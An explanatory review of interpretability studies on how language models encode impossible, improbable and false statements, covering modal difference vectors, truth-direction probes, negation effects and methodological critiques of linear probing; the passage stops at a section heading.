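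Part of that drop comes from the cut-off, which separates absurd events from ordinary ones and so leaves many mildly odd events, such as a boy tutoring a nanny, on the ordinary side. Even the classifier that used human ratings got only 73% of the nanny sentences right after training on the laptop ones. The probes scored lower still, and Kauf and colleagues infer that violations of a verb's requirements have a different pattern in the activations from events that are merely unlikely.

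The tests on passive sentences give more direct evidence of a shortcut. In the early layers, probes trained on active sentences scored between 0.35 and 0.44 on passive ones, which is worse than guessing. "The teacher bought the laptop" has its nouns in the same order as "The teacher was bought by the laptop", so a probe that relies on noun order will get the passive version wrong. Probes that Kauf and colleagues trained on both voices did about as well as probes trained and tested on one voice. The later layers therefore contain a signal that holds when the word order changes, but a probe finds it reliably only if the training sentences rule out the shortcut.

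Nearly all the impossible events in these tests were animacy violations, so a score of 0.98 says nothing about cakes in freezers.

### Building a modal difference vector

Lepori and colleagues began with Hu and colleagues' items, including the freezer cake. They asked whether models represent modal categories directly as features, or whether the categories show up only in unreliable probabilities. Each item has one ending per category, so they could compare six pairs of categories. For each pair, they computed a direction they call a modal difference vector.

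To build the vector for probable and impossible events, they went through the items one at a time:

1. Run the model on the impossible sentence, such as "Someone built a bridge out of soup."
2. Run it separately on the probable one, "Someone built a bridge out of steel."
3. Record the activations at the final full stop of each sentence, at the same layer.
4. Subtract the probable sentence's activations from the impossible sentence's.

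The vector is the average of these differences over all the items:

v = average of (h_impossible − h_probable)

Averaging matters because a single difference reflects much that is unrelated to possibility. The difference for the bridge pair reflects everything that distinguishes soup from steel, including that soup is food. Freezers and ovens don't differ in that way, so the "food" part shrinks as more pairs are averaged. The average keeps whatever the impossible endings tend to share and the probable ones lack. That may include impossibility, but it also includes anything else that goes along with it in these items, such as being a less expected word.

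To classify a new pair of sentences, Lepori and colleagues compute each sentence's projection on the vector. Like a linear probe's output, the projection is a weighted sum of the sentence's activations, with the vector's entries as the weights. They classify the sentence with the larger projection as the impossible one.

Take the toy model with two activations again, and build a vector from only two pairs:

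- Bridge: soup (3.0, 1.0) minus steel (1.0, 2.0) gives (2.0, −1.0).
- Cake: freezer (2.0, 0.5) minus oven (0.4, 1.0) gives (1.6, −0.5).
- The average is v = (1.8, −0.75).

Now suppose that the model processes two new sentences, with activations of (2.5, 3.0) for "Someone chilled a drink using fire" and (1.0, 2.5) for the version with ice:

- Fire: 1.8 × 2.5 − 0.75 × 3.0 = 2.25.
- Ice: 1.8 × 1.0 − 0.75 × 2.5 ≈ −0.08.

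Fire has the larger projection, so the method gets this pair right. Unlike the linear probe, the method has no bias term and doesn't adjust weights step by step. This helps with only seventy items, because an average has much less freedom than a probe to fit them by accident.

The researchers still had to choose a layer for each pair of categories. Like Lee, they rotated through five parts of the data, building a vector from four and testing it on the fifth. They kept the layer with the best score, or the median one if several tied, then rebuilt the vector at that layer from all the items. The method, contrastive activation addition, comes from research on steering. Lepori and colleagues did some preliminary steering, but in their main tests they only read the activations.

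### Ranking is easier than judging

The method is correct on a pair in this test if the impossible sentence scores higher than its partner. Suppose the toy model has activations of (4.0, 1.0) for a sentence about smashing a pumpkin with a leaf and (3.0, 1.0) for one about smashing it with a hammer. The projections are 6.45 and 4.65, so the method is right again. But the hammer sentence describes an ordinary event and has twice the score of the sentence about chilling a drink with fire. No cut-off would label all four sentences correctly, even though the method ranked both pairs correctly.

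The researchers also specify that exactly one of the two sentences is impossible, which isn't known for ordinary text. Someone who reads "Someone cleaned the floor with a hat" has no partner sentence to compare it with. Kauf and colleagues' probes had the harder task because they labelled each sentence separately with one fixed cut-off. A pairwise accuracy of 85% is therefore not comparable to a probe's accuracy of 85% on single sentences, and we should expect the same direction to do worse at sorting sentences one by one.

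Pairing also helps because whatever the two sentences share contributes about equally to both projections and mostly cancels. The same happens with probabilities in minimal pairs, so the comparison between the two methods is fair in this respect.

### Tests on new sentences

Success on held-out items from the same collection would show only that the vectors work on items written by the same people to the same template, so Lepori and colleagues tested them on three other collections. One came from *The Development of Modal Intuitions* (Goulding, Khan and colleagues, 2024), in which 123 children and 40 adults judged whether each of 78 ordinary, improbable and impossible events could happen. The others were Vega-Mendoza and colleagues' sentences, like the one about the stamp that discovers a cure, and Kauf and colleagues' pairs.

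| Collection | Example | Probable | Improbable | Impossible | Inconceivable | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (source of the vectors) | bake a cake inside an oven, an airfryer, a freezer, a sigh | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Goulding and colleagues | clean a car, a road, a cloud | yes | yes | yes | no | none |
| Vega-Mendoza and colleagues | research funded by a traveler or a microscope | yes | yes | no | yes | misleading related word |
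| Kauf and colleagues | the teacher bought the laptop, and the reverse | yes | yes | no | yes | same words, different order |

The eleven models were four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of OLMo 2 and two of Gemma 2. The largest has 13 billion parameters.

Lepori and colleagues compared the vectors with three other ways of ranking the same pairs. The first was the total log probability of each sentence. The second used principal components, the directions along which a model's activations vary most. The researchers computed the top three from ordinary Wikipedia text at each layer and kept whichever component and layer best separated each pair of categories in Hu and colleagues' items. If one of these general directions had worked as well as a modal difference vector, there would have been little reason to think the vector had isolated anything specific. The third applied the same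 selection procedure to random directions, which shows how well a direction can separate the categories by chance when it is the best of many tried across layers.

In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the modal difference vectors on average matched or beat all of these baselines in every comparison the new collections allowed. In some comparisons, they beat probability by a large margin.

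This result shows that the activations contain information about modal category that the sentence's probability doesn't reveal. It is harder to say how much more they contain, because the comparison favours the vectors in two ways. Lepori and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the vector's direction and layer, while the probability score uses no labels. They also used the sentence's total probability as the baseline. Adjusting it for token count and word frequency, as Hu and colleagues did, might have narrowed the gap.

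### Small models

The six models below two billion parameters gave mixed results. Their vectors always did worse than those of the larger models, and did worse than plain probability at telling probable from inconceivable sentences. The vectors came from sentences like the one about the sigh, while the new inconceivable sentences were animacy violations. Lepori and colleagues conclude that small models have no single direction that reliably covers both faults. The larger models' vectors did much better on the new sentences, which is some evidence that these models represent the two faults in a similar way.

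The figure of two billion parameters is uncertain because size, age and training data change together in this sample. Four of the six small models are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, while the larger models are all several years newer and were trained on far more text. We can't tell which of these differences produced the jump.

### Pairs designed to mislead

Some of the new pairs are adversarial, meaning that an obvious cue favours the wrong sentence or is missing. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is impossible, but "microscope" is more closely related to research than "traveler", which ends the possible version. Probability scores failed on pairs like these in Michaelov and colleagues' study. They also failed systematically here, but the modal difference vectors reliably identified the right sentence.

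This is the study's best evidence that the vectors measure more than probability. Such evidence is needed because activations contain a good deal of information about probability. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a simple linear regression on the activations at a token recovered a substantial part of the average log probability of the text up to that point. A vector built from impossible and probable sentences could easily have picked up that signal, since the impossible ones are also less probable. If it had picked up only that signal, it would have identified the traveler sentence as the odd one out, as the probability score did.

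However, projections on principal components, which reflect general variation in Wikipedia text, were also enough to separate the traveler and microscope pairs, perhaps because living and lifeless nouns differ so much throughout the language. Principal components failed on the pairs with identical words in a different order, where probability did well. Only the modal difference vectors did well on both types of pairs.

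These adversarial pairs are all animacy violations or reversals of ordinary sentences, and none contains an impossible event in Lepori and colleagues' sense. The study did not test the vectors on pairs where the words favour a physically impossible event over a possible one, as they might for cooling soup with an oven rather than with a snowdrift. The vectors withstood misleading cues for inconceivable events, but we can only assume that they would do the same for impossible ones.

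### One collection with new impossible events

The table of collections also shows how little evidence there is on new kinds of impossibility. Apart from the items that supplied the vectors, only Goulding and colleagues' collection has impossible events, so both comparisons that involve them (probable with impossible, and improbable with impossible) rest on that collection alone. It has no inconceivable events, so only Hu and colleagues' own items test whether a direction can separate impossible events from inconceivable ones.

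Still, the collection is a good test in one respect. Hu and colleagues' impossible events break physical laws, while Goulding and colleagues' include violations of biological limits, such as how long someone can stay awake. A vector that captured only something like "wrong temperature" or "wrong material" would be unlikely to rank the biological cases correctly.

Brown University's announcement of the study, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, reports that the vectors distinguished even categories as similar as improbable and impossible events with roughly 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The announcement doesn't specify which sentences this figure refers to. If it is the result on new collections, it depends on a small number of pairs. If the 78 events divide evenly among the categories, there are 26 improbable-impossible pairs, and 85% of 26 is 22. For a single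 model, the usual 95% confidence interval around 22 out of 26 runs from about 66% to 94%. Averaging over five models doesn't narrow it much, because all five ranked the same pairs.

The vectors very probably transfer from violations of physical laws to violations of biological laws at better than chance. One small dataset can't establish that they would also transfer to perpetual motion machines, objects in two places at once, or effects that come before their causes.

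### The order in which distinctions appear

In a second study, Lepori and colleagues looked at how the six distinctions develop. They compared models of different sizes, layers within a model, and copies of OLMo 2 7B saved during training. This time they used only Hu and colleagues' items, because no other collection covers all four categories.

The distinctions appeared in broadly the same order with increasing model size, layer depth and training time. Inconceivable sentences became separable from the others first, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

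Hu and colleagues had also found that surprisal separated improbable from impossible events late in training. But they saw no substantial change in surprisal from small to large models, whereas the modal difference vectors became more accurate. A larger model may thus have a clearer internal distinction without showing it in its word probabilities.

Lepori and colleagues reasonably describe the order as a development from coarse to fine distinctions. It also fits the idea that models learn which words belong together before they learn what can physically happen, since a model can represent "sigh" and "yesterday" as abstract without representing what anyone is doing with them. The distinction that comes last is also hard for children. Goulding and colleagues found that people of every age they tested, from five-year-olds to adults, judged improbable events more slowly than ordinary or impossible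 ones.

The accuracies behind this ordering are slightly inflated. For the comparisons of size and training, Lepori and colleagues report the layer with the best held-out score, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than that layer would get on new items. This should affect all six distinctions, so it probably matters little for their order.

### Predicting where people disagree

Researchers assigned the labels in these tests, and the people who sorted Hu and colleagues' items often chose a different category. A direction that follows human ideas of possibility should give intermediate values to events that people disagree about. Lepori and colleagues tested this by projecting each sentence on three vectors (probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable). They then used the three resulting numbers as inputs to a logistic regression, the same kind of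 formula as a linear probe, to predict the share of people who would choose each category.

Each sentence's result was predicted by a regression fitted to all the other sentences in the same collection. The vectors predicted people's answers more accurately than sentence probability, principal components or random directions did, and they were also better at predicting which sentences would divide people.

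These examples for Gemma 2 9B come from Goulding and colleagues' collection. The numbers are the predicted and actual shares of adults who call each event possible.

| Someone is about to… | People | Prediction from the vectors | Prediction from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
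| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The predictions from probability barely change from one event to the next, because a regression with an almost uninformative input predicts close to the overall share of "possible" answers every time. The prediction is even very slightly higher for staying awake for five years than for five hours. The predictions from the vectors fall as the time gets longer, so five days, about which people are divided, gets an intermediate prediction.

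The sleep sentences differ only in "hours", "days" and "years". All three words are common, and none is strange after "stay awake for 5". To rank the sentences, a model needs some information about how long people can go without sleep. It could have learned this from sentences about sleep records, without a theory of why sleep is necessary, but the information is still about the event rather than the kind of noun. Lepori and colleagues chose the examples in the table as illustrations, so they show the method at its best.

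This study also partly answers the objection that the method only ranks pairs, since the regression gives each sentence its own prediction. But the researchers had to fit the regression to human answers about closely related sentences, so the prediction for the cloud depends on people's answers about the car and the road. Those answers supply the cut-off, which the ranking test did not use.

The vectors also beat the baselines on Hu and colleagues' items, but that test is not fully independent. Lepori and colleagues left out each sentence in turn when fitting the regression, but they had already used all the sentences to build the vectors. The results on Goulding and colleagues' events are therefore stronger evidence. Removing any one of the three vectors made predictions significantly worse for Hu and colleagues' four-way sorting task, but made no significant difference for the simpler yes-or-no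 tasks.

In the announcement, Lepori says that where people split evenly between "impossible" and "improbable", the models also assigned roughly 50%. More exactly, the regression assigned roughly 50%. The language models were never asked for a judgement, and their own word probabilities, as the table shows, do not contain a judgement that people would recognise.

### What the directions correlate with

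In the last of the four studies, Lepori and colleagues tried to find out what the vectors measure. They projected sentences that people had already rated for various qualities onto the same three vectors, and checked which ratings rose or fell with the projections. Most of the ratings cover 2,000 short, varied sentences from a neuroscience study, and include how easy each sentence is to picture, how grammatical it is, and how much it brings physical objects to mind. Ratings of how likely an event is came from Hu and colleagues.

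The probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with how likely people thought the events were, and much less with the other qualities tested. The comparison is uneven, though, because the likelihood ratings were for the same sentences used to build the vector. People had rated the probable events far more likely than the improbable ones, so any direction that separates those two groups must correlate with the ratings. The other qualities were measured on unrelated sentences, where a strong correlation is much harder to get.

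The improbable–impossible vector is the most relevant to impossibility and the hardest to interpret. It correlated with how likely the event is, how easy it is to picture, whether the sentence makes sense, and whether it is grammatical. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that this range of correlations makes it difficult to say what distinguishes possible from impossible events in the models. The vector could be a direction for impossibility that naturally correlates with all these qualities, or a mixture of several weaker signals that together happen to separate the two groups.

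The impossible–inconceivable vector gave a neater pattern. It correlated with imageability, which is how easily people can picture what a sentence describes, and with physical objects and places. Lepori and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test on people, that people may use imagination to tell the impossible from the inconceivable. This would agree with the philosophical tradition, going back to David Hume, that ties conceivability to imagination.

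The vector was built from seventy differences between words like "freezer" and words like "sigh", so it may simply point from concrete nouns to abstract ones, which would fit the same correlations. Sentences with concrete nouns are easier to picture and bring more objects and places to mind, whether or not the events in them could happen. Comparing sentences about impossible events with inconceivable sentences made only of concrete nouns, such as one about a laptop buying a teacher, would separate these explanations. No collection outside Hu and colleagues' contains both kinds of sentence, so the study couldn't make this comparison on new sentences.

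### "Something like an understanding"

In its summary of the results, Brown University wrote that language models understand the real world on a basic level, or have "at least something like an understanding". Lepori was more specific and more cautious, saying the work provides some evidence that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world".

The conference paper makes a narrower claim, that models have more reliable information about modal categories than their probabilities suggest. The experiments support this well, showing that a very simple method can decode impossibility in several families of models and that the direction transfers to at least some new events. Concluding that the models encode causal constraints is a larger step. A model that had encoded how heat works could use that to reject baking a cake in a freezer and accept chilling a drink there,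 but a model that had only learned which containers and tools go with which activities would often give the same answers.

Lepori and colleagues propose writing a controlled set of sentences that break different physical principles, then checking whether the existing vectors rank each sentence as impossible. If a vector from the cake and bridge items also picked out sentences about objects that pass through walls or weigh less when someone adds to them, with vocabulary as ordinary as in the possible versions, word associations would be a much weaker explanation for its success. If the vector worked for some principles and failed for others, the failures would show which physical constraints the models' activations leave out.

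## Whether models encode impossibility separately from falsehood

Sentences about impossible events are also false. Nobody has baked a cake in a freezer, but people have baked cakes in ovens and air fryers. A direction that separates the freezer sentence from the other two could therefore represent falsehood in general. Hu and colleagues' items can't show whether it does because they include no plain factual errors. A proper test needs both contingent falsehoods, such as "Paris is the capital of Spain", and impossible statements, such as "Some squares are circles".

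A model may treat an impossible statement simply as a very false one. If so, true, false and impossible statements should lie in that order along one direction in the activations, and a probe trained only on true and false statements should rate the impossible ones as the most false. If the model represents impossibility separately, impossible statements should differ from false ones along some other direction. Comparing these possibilities requires a direction for truth, but models' representation of truth has turned out to be more complicated than a single direction.

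### Truth directions

A truth direction is a direction in a model's activations along which true statements mostly lie towards one end and false statements towards the other. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for one using pairs like "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini subtracted the activations at one sentence's full stop from those at the other's for each pair, then computed the direction along which these differences were largest overall. The method needs true/false labels only at the last step, to decide which end of the direction corresponds to true statements.

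In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, the direction had an AUC of 0.938 on held-out pairs about common facts, and an ordinary linear probe reached 0.989. On more obscure facts, these fell to 0.792 and 0.854 respectively. When Vicidomini gave the model 200 of the obscure statements to complete, it got only 32% right, so it had probably never learned the facts behind some of the statements labelled false. Falsehood and impossibility differ in this respect, because rejecting "Paris is the capital of Spain" takes some geography, while rejecting "Some squares are circles" only requires knowing what the words mean.

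*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests why a program trained to predict words would represent truth, based on a toy model with one layer. The model processes sequences that give an attribute of one subject and then an attribute of another. If the first attribute is correct, the second probably is too, so the model should predict it confidently, but if the first is wrong, the model should spread its probability more widely. When the first attribute is correct, parts of the model's activations cancel out, and a rescaling step then enlarges what is left, which sharpens the prediction.

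By the same reasoning, a model would benefit from representing impossibility separately from falsehood if the text that follows an impossible statement differs from the text that follows a mistake. This is only a conjecture, but the text may well differ, since square circles appear mostly in philosophy and jokes, while wrong capital cities appear in careless essays.

### When a probe ranks statements the wrong way round

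Vicidomini also fitted a direction to affirmative statements. Its AUC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, such as "The Sun is not a planet".

A direction that carried no information about negated statements would score about 0.5. A score of 0.079 means that the false statement got the higher truth score in about 92% of pairs. Reversing the sign of every score reverses every comparison, so if there are no ties:

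AUC of reversed scores = 1 − AUC of original scores

Here that gives 0.921. The direction therefore separates true from false negated statements quite well, but it points the wrong way for them.

An AUC near chance can hide two strong results in opposite directions. Suppose a probe registers only whether the two nouns in a sentence belong together and ignores the word "not". It gives 0.9 to both "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is not a star", and 0.2 to both "The Sun is a planet" and "The Sun is not a planet". Its AUC is 1 on the affirmative statements, where it ranks the true one higher, and 0 on the negated ones, where it reverses the order. Pooling all four statements gives an AUC of 0.5, the same as a probe that carries no information.

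Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, probes began to rank negated statements correctly too. A probe from an early layer may therefore measure something that coincides with truth only in sentences without "not".

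Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler showed in 2024 that two directions together can handle negation. One separates true from false in any sentence, while the other reverses when the sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction dominates in early layers and the general one in later layers, with the two about equally strong at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) found sets of five perpendicular directions in the three largest of their five models. Changing the activations along these directions or mixtures of them nearly always switched the model's yes-or-no answers about simple facts.

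### True, false and neither

Even without negation, "true" and "false" are not exact opposites. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) added a third class, statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model can't have learned anything about. In sixteen models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained one probe to separate true statements from the rest, another for false statements and another for statements about invented things.

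The researchers measured how many independent directions "true" and "false" amount to, on a scale where exact opposites score 1 and the maximum is 2, and the result was 1.93. If all the statements lay on one line, with the invented ones in the middle, the two directions would be exact opposites. Probes trained only on true and false statements also often labelled the invented ones true or false with confidence. A two-way probe gives every statement a score, including those that belong to neither class.

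Paradoxes are an extreme case, because "This sentence is false" would be true if it were false. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, adapts an argument by the logician Alfred Tarski to conclude that no probe can capture truth completely. For example, if a sentence says that the probe will label it false, either label will be wrong. Such sentences are rare in ordinary text, but the paradoxes Lee used include "This sentence is false."

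Some datasets used to find truth directions contain impossible statements labelled only as false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses five types of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. "A triangle has three sides" is definitional, and a counterpart such as "A triangle has four sides" is necessarily false. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type also separated true from false statements well in the others. A probe trained only on empirical statements can therefore detect definitional errors, so the two kinds of falsehood probably share a signal.

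Ying and colleagues removed the directions that all five types of statement had in common and then trained new probes on each type. These probes still worked on the type they were trained on, but did little better than chance on the others. The activations for definitional statements must therefore contain some information about truth that is specific to them. That information might reflect the fact that a false definition could not have been true, or only the way people phrase definitions. The study never compared false definitional statements with false empirical ones, so we can't tell which from its results.

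Arithmetic is another source of necessary falsehoods, since 37 + 15 could not have been 53. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became decodable much later for equations than for statements about which country a city is in. But it also became decodable late for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five, and false statements of this kind could have been true. The delay seems to depend on how much the model has to work out, so it is not evidence of a separate signal for impossibility.

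### Lee's first experiment

Lee addressed impossibility directly in a study of Gemma 3 4B, published in August 2026 and later revised. The revision changed both the materials and the questions, so figures from the two versions can't be compared.

In the first version, Lee told the model to label each of the 85 philosophical prompts "coherent", "contradiction", "paradox" or "underdetermined". It gave the expected label for 47 of them, or 55.3%. Most of the errors came from a habit of answering "paradox":

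| Expected label | Prompts | Labelled "paradox" by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Paradox | 32 | 31 |
| Contradiction | 24 | 12 |
| Underdetermined | 12 | 7 |
| Coherent | 17 | 8 |

A model that always answered "paradox" would have been right on 32 prompts, so the score of 47 is weak evidence about whether the tested model can tell the kinds apart.

The probes had the simpler task of separating coherent statements from all the others. Their balanced accuracy was 0.50 before the first layer, where the activations reflect only the last token of the prompt. It rose to 0.69 at layer 12 and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18, compared with 0.67 for the model's own answers. Another set of probes, trained to predict whether the model would answer "coherent", reached 0.92 at layer 17. The activations at that depth may match the answer the model is about to give more closely than the correct answer, but the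 0.92 estimate is unstable because the model answered "coherent" only twelve times.

Lee also looked for more specific signals with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active for three of the 32 paradox prompts (9%) and for no other prompts, but those three may share a turn of phrase. Lee calls such features candidates for further study.

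We can't tell from these results whether models encode impossibility separately from falsehood, because the first version had no plain falsehoods. It paired the square that is also a circle with "A square is drawn inside a circle", which describes an ordinary drawing. A probe could separate the two by detecting something that plain falsehoods such as "Paris is the capital of Spain" also have.

Lee declines to conclude that the model represents impossibility, for reasons that mostly don't depend on this gap. The researcher defined the classes, and a liar sentence, a square circle and a rebuilt ship go wrong in different ways. The model often merged them into "paradox". A probe can also decode a property that plays no part in producing the model's answer, and a feature in a sparse autoencoder need not match a human concept. The model seems to register something broader, which Lee paraphrases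 as "this statement resists an ordinary coherent reading". This could be a real shared signal for violated expectations, or the model may have learned during its training as an assistant that "paradox" is a good reply to any puzzling claim.

Lee would call the signal a concept only if further tests showed that it works for new systems of rules, in other domains and in other models, and that the model uses it to reach its judgement.

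### Lee's revised experiment

The revised version presents each of fifteen topics in five forms, including a true statement, a plain falsehood and an impossible statement. This let Lee train a truth probe and then see how it scored the impossible statements. The probe's AUC was 0.93 for impossible against true statements and 0.20 for impossible against false ones.

An AUC of 0.20 is evidence that the scores distinguish impossible statements from false ones, since scores that didn't would give about 0.5. With fifteen statements of each kind there are 225 pairs, and the same kind scored higher in about 180 of them. If the scores were unrelated to the difference, a result this far from 0.5 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

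A high score on the probe must mean "false". If it meant "true", an AUC of 0.93 would mean that the probe nearly always rated the impossible statements truer than the true ones, and 0.20 that it usually rated them less true than the false ones. The probe would then be ranking false statements above true ones, the opposite of what it learned in training. With a high score meaning "false", the probe rated the impossible statements falser than the true statements in 93% of pairs, but less false than the plain falsehoods in 80% of pairs.

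This reasoning assumes that both figures give the chance that the impossible statement has the higher score. If the convention changed between the two comparisons, 0.20 would put the impossible statements beyond the false ones. The consistent reading is much more natural, and it puts the impossible statements between the true and the false ones on the truth direction. On that reading, they are not simply very false statements, which should lie at the far end.

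An intermediate position doesn't mean the model treats a square circle as half true. The probe learned whatever distinguishes true statements from ordinary errors, and part of that may be a clash with a remembered fact. "Paris is the capital of Spain" clashes with a fact that appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, while a square circle may produce less of that signal. Statements about the invented city of Staakess show the same limitation, because a probe trained on two classes has no category for a third.

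Lee also trained a probe to detect impossibility itself, and its AUC was 1.00, whereas reversing the truth probe's scores would rank only 80% of the pairs of impossible and false statements correctly. There is also a geometric reason to think that the impossibility probe uses different information. If the statements differed only by their position on one line, with the impossible ones in the middle, no linear probe could separate them from both the true and the false ones, because a linear probe can cut off one end of a line but not its middle. The perfect score is limited evidence, however, because it rests on only fifteen topics.

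The model's activations separated falsehoods from impossible statements, but most of its answers did not. It labelled 12 of the 15 plain falsehoods "contradiction", a term that strictly applies to impossibilities such as a square circle. This may partly be loose wording, since people often say that a false claim contradicts the facts. Lepori and colleagues found a similar mismatch between activations and word probabilities. In both cases, testing only the output would have underestimated the information inside the model.

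The mismatch also counts against the claim that the model used the distinction when choosing its label, because it should then have used "contradiction" only for the impossible statements. Either the signal did not affect the answer, or something else outweighed it, such as a tendency to give the same label to anything that sounds wrong.

Lee also reports that the impossibility direction partly overlaps with a direction for semantic anomaly. A semantically anomalous sentence is grammatical but doesn't make sense, as in Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." The probe's perfect score could therefore be partly due to the strangeness of the sentences. Lepori and colleagues' vector for improbable and impossible events raises the same concern, since it correlated with whether people thought a sentence made sense.

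Impossible statements that sound normal would help separate impossibility from strangeness. "There is a largest prime number" is a necessary falsehood, but its wording is ordinary, and a reader who has never seen the proof might well believe it. If Lee's impossibility probe grouped it with the square circles, strangeness could not explain the result. If the probe grouped it with the wrong capital cities, the direction would be closer to a detector of odd descriptions.

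## What a successful probe leaves unproved

Lee's impossibility probe scored perfectly on held-out topics, but it may have been detecting strangeness instead of impossibility. A larger set of similar statements would have the same problem, so a high score doesn't show that a model tracks impossibility. Most of the arguments for this conclusion were made before researchers started looking for impossibility in language models.

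### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists also train linear classifiers, for example to predict from a brain scan which of two pictures a person is looking at. When the classifier succeeds, many infer that the scanned region represents the difference between the pictures. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information.

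Like a linear classifier, a neuron adds up its inputs with different weights. So if a linear classifier can read something from a brain region's activity, it seems that the next region could read it too. This argument is even more tempting for a language model, because each attention head and each MLP begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, as a linear probe does.

A linear classifier will use any difference that separates its training examples, whether or not anything in the brain responds to that difference. For example, the primary visual cortex has tiny columns of cells that respond to lines at particular angles, and a classifier can identify from a brain scan which angle a person is seeing. The scans are too coarse to show individual columns, so the classifier must get its information less directly. Researchers disagree about whether it relies on small biases in how the scan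 samples the columns, on the way the region maps the visual field, or on activity caused by the edges of the picture.

Higher classifier accuracy doesn't show that a brain region specializes in the property being predicted. In one study, classifiers predicted the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from a region called V5/MT+. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ respond to direction, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Ranking the two regions by classifier accuracy would therefore suggest that the wrong one specializes in motion.

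A probe for impossibility could go wrong in the same way. If an unexpected last word slightly shifts the activations at the full stop in some direction, the probe could use that shift to label most sentences correctly, even if no later part of the model responds to it. Ritchie and colleagues add that a match with behaviour is not enough, because a brain region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses but is not itself used. Lee's other probes, which predicted the model's own answers, are open to this objection. Testing it requires changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change.

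### The information was already in the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make a more general objection. They start from entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. If half of a set of sentences are impossible, the label T of a random sentence has an entropy of 1 bit. The information that the activations R carry about the label is the amount by which they reduce this uncertainty:

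I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

A model computes its activations from the sentence S, and processing something can never add information about the label. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

A model's knowledge of heat adds nothing because the formula describes an ideal reader who already knows the right label for every sentence and only needs to find out which sentence it is. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so this reader could work back from the activations to the sentence. The inequality therefore also holds in the other direction, and the two quantities are equal.

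A network with random weights or an encrypted copy of a sentence would also contain information about impossibility, as long as different sentences gave different results. In this sense, nearly any system that takes in a sentence contains such information, so finding it in a model's activations can't be evidence that the model has learned something.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to preferring simple probes. A probe's score gives a lower limit on the information in the activations, and a better probe gives a limit closer to the true value, so they recommend using the best probe available, however complex. The important measure is the gain over a baseline, so they compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. BERT predicted parts of speech better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. For labelling the grammatical relations between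 words, where context matters more, BERT provided at most 12% more information than fastText in English.

Some of the estimated gains were negative, although the theory rules that out, because probes trained on limited data couldn't extract everything. This points to the best reply to the argument, which Pimentel and colleagues accept. The ideal reader doesn't exist, and information can be easier or harder to extract. For example, the retina contains all the visual information a person can act on, but not in a form that can easily guide action. Much of seeing consists of putting that information into a more usable form.

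A linear probe's success shows that information is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. A weighted sum over the letters of "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" can't separate it from the oven version in a way that carries over to new sentences, but a weighted sum over the activations in a model's middle layers sometimes can. The model may still not use that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value of some property, so knowing that property could not have helped the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict it.

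### More dimensions than sentences

Lee's 85 prompts are points in a 2,560-dimensional space, so a probe can fit any of the 2^85 (about 4 × 10^25) possible ways to label them unless the points line up in some special way.

On graph paper, a straight line can separate three points in any way, as long as they don't all lie on one line. This can fail with four points, for instance when each pair of opposite corners of a square has a different label. In general, separation is guaranteed for up to one more point than there are dimensions. The guarantee doesn't hold before Gemma's first layer, where all 85 prompts have the same activations, so no probe can separate them.

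Other methods have the same weakness. *Vectorizing Classical Tamil* (2026) tests canonical correlation analysis, which searches two sets of vectors for the weighted sums that match best. With 256 dimensions and between 100 and 393 pairs of vectors, the method found a correlation of 1.000 in random noise. Compressing the vectors to 32 dimensions reduced this only to 0.905 for 100 pairs and 0.542 for 393.

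Only a probe's scores on held-out sentences count, and even these can mislead if a test sentence is closely related to one in the training set. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that this error inflated the results of earlier versions of the work. Kirin had built several examples from each question and split them at random, so the same questions appeared in both training and test sets. Grouped folds like Lee's remove the problem.

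### Properties that come with impossibility

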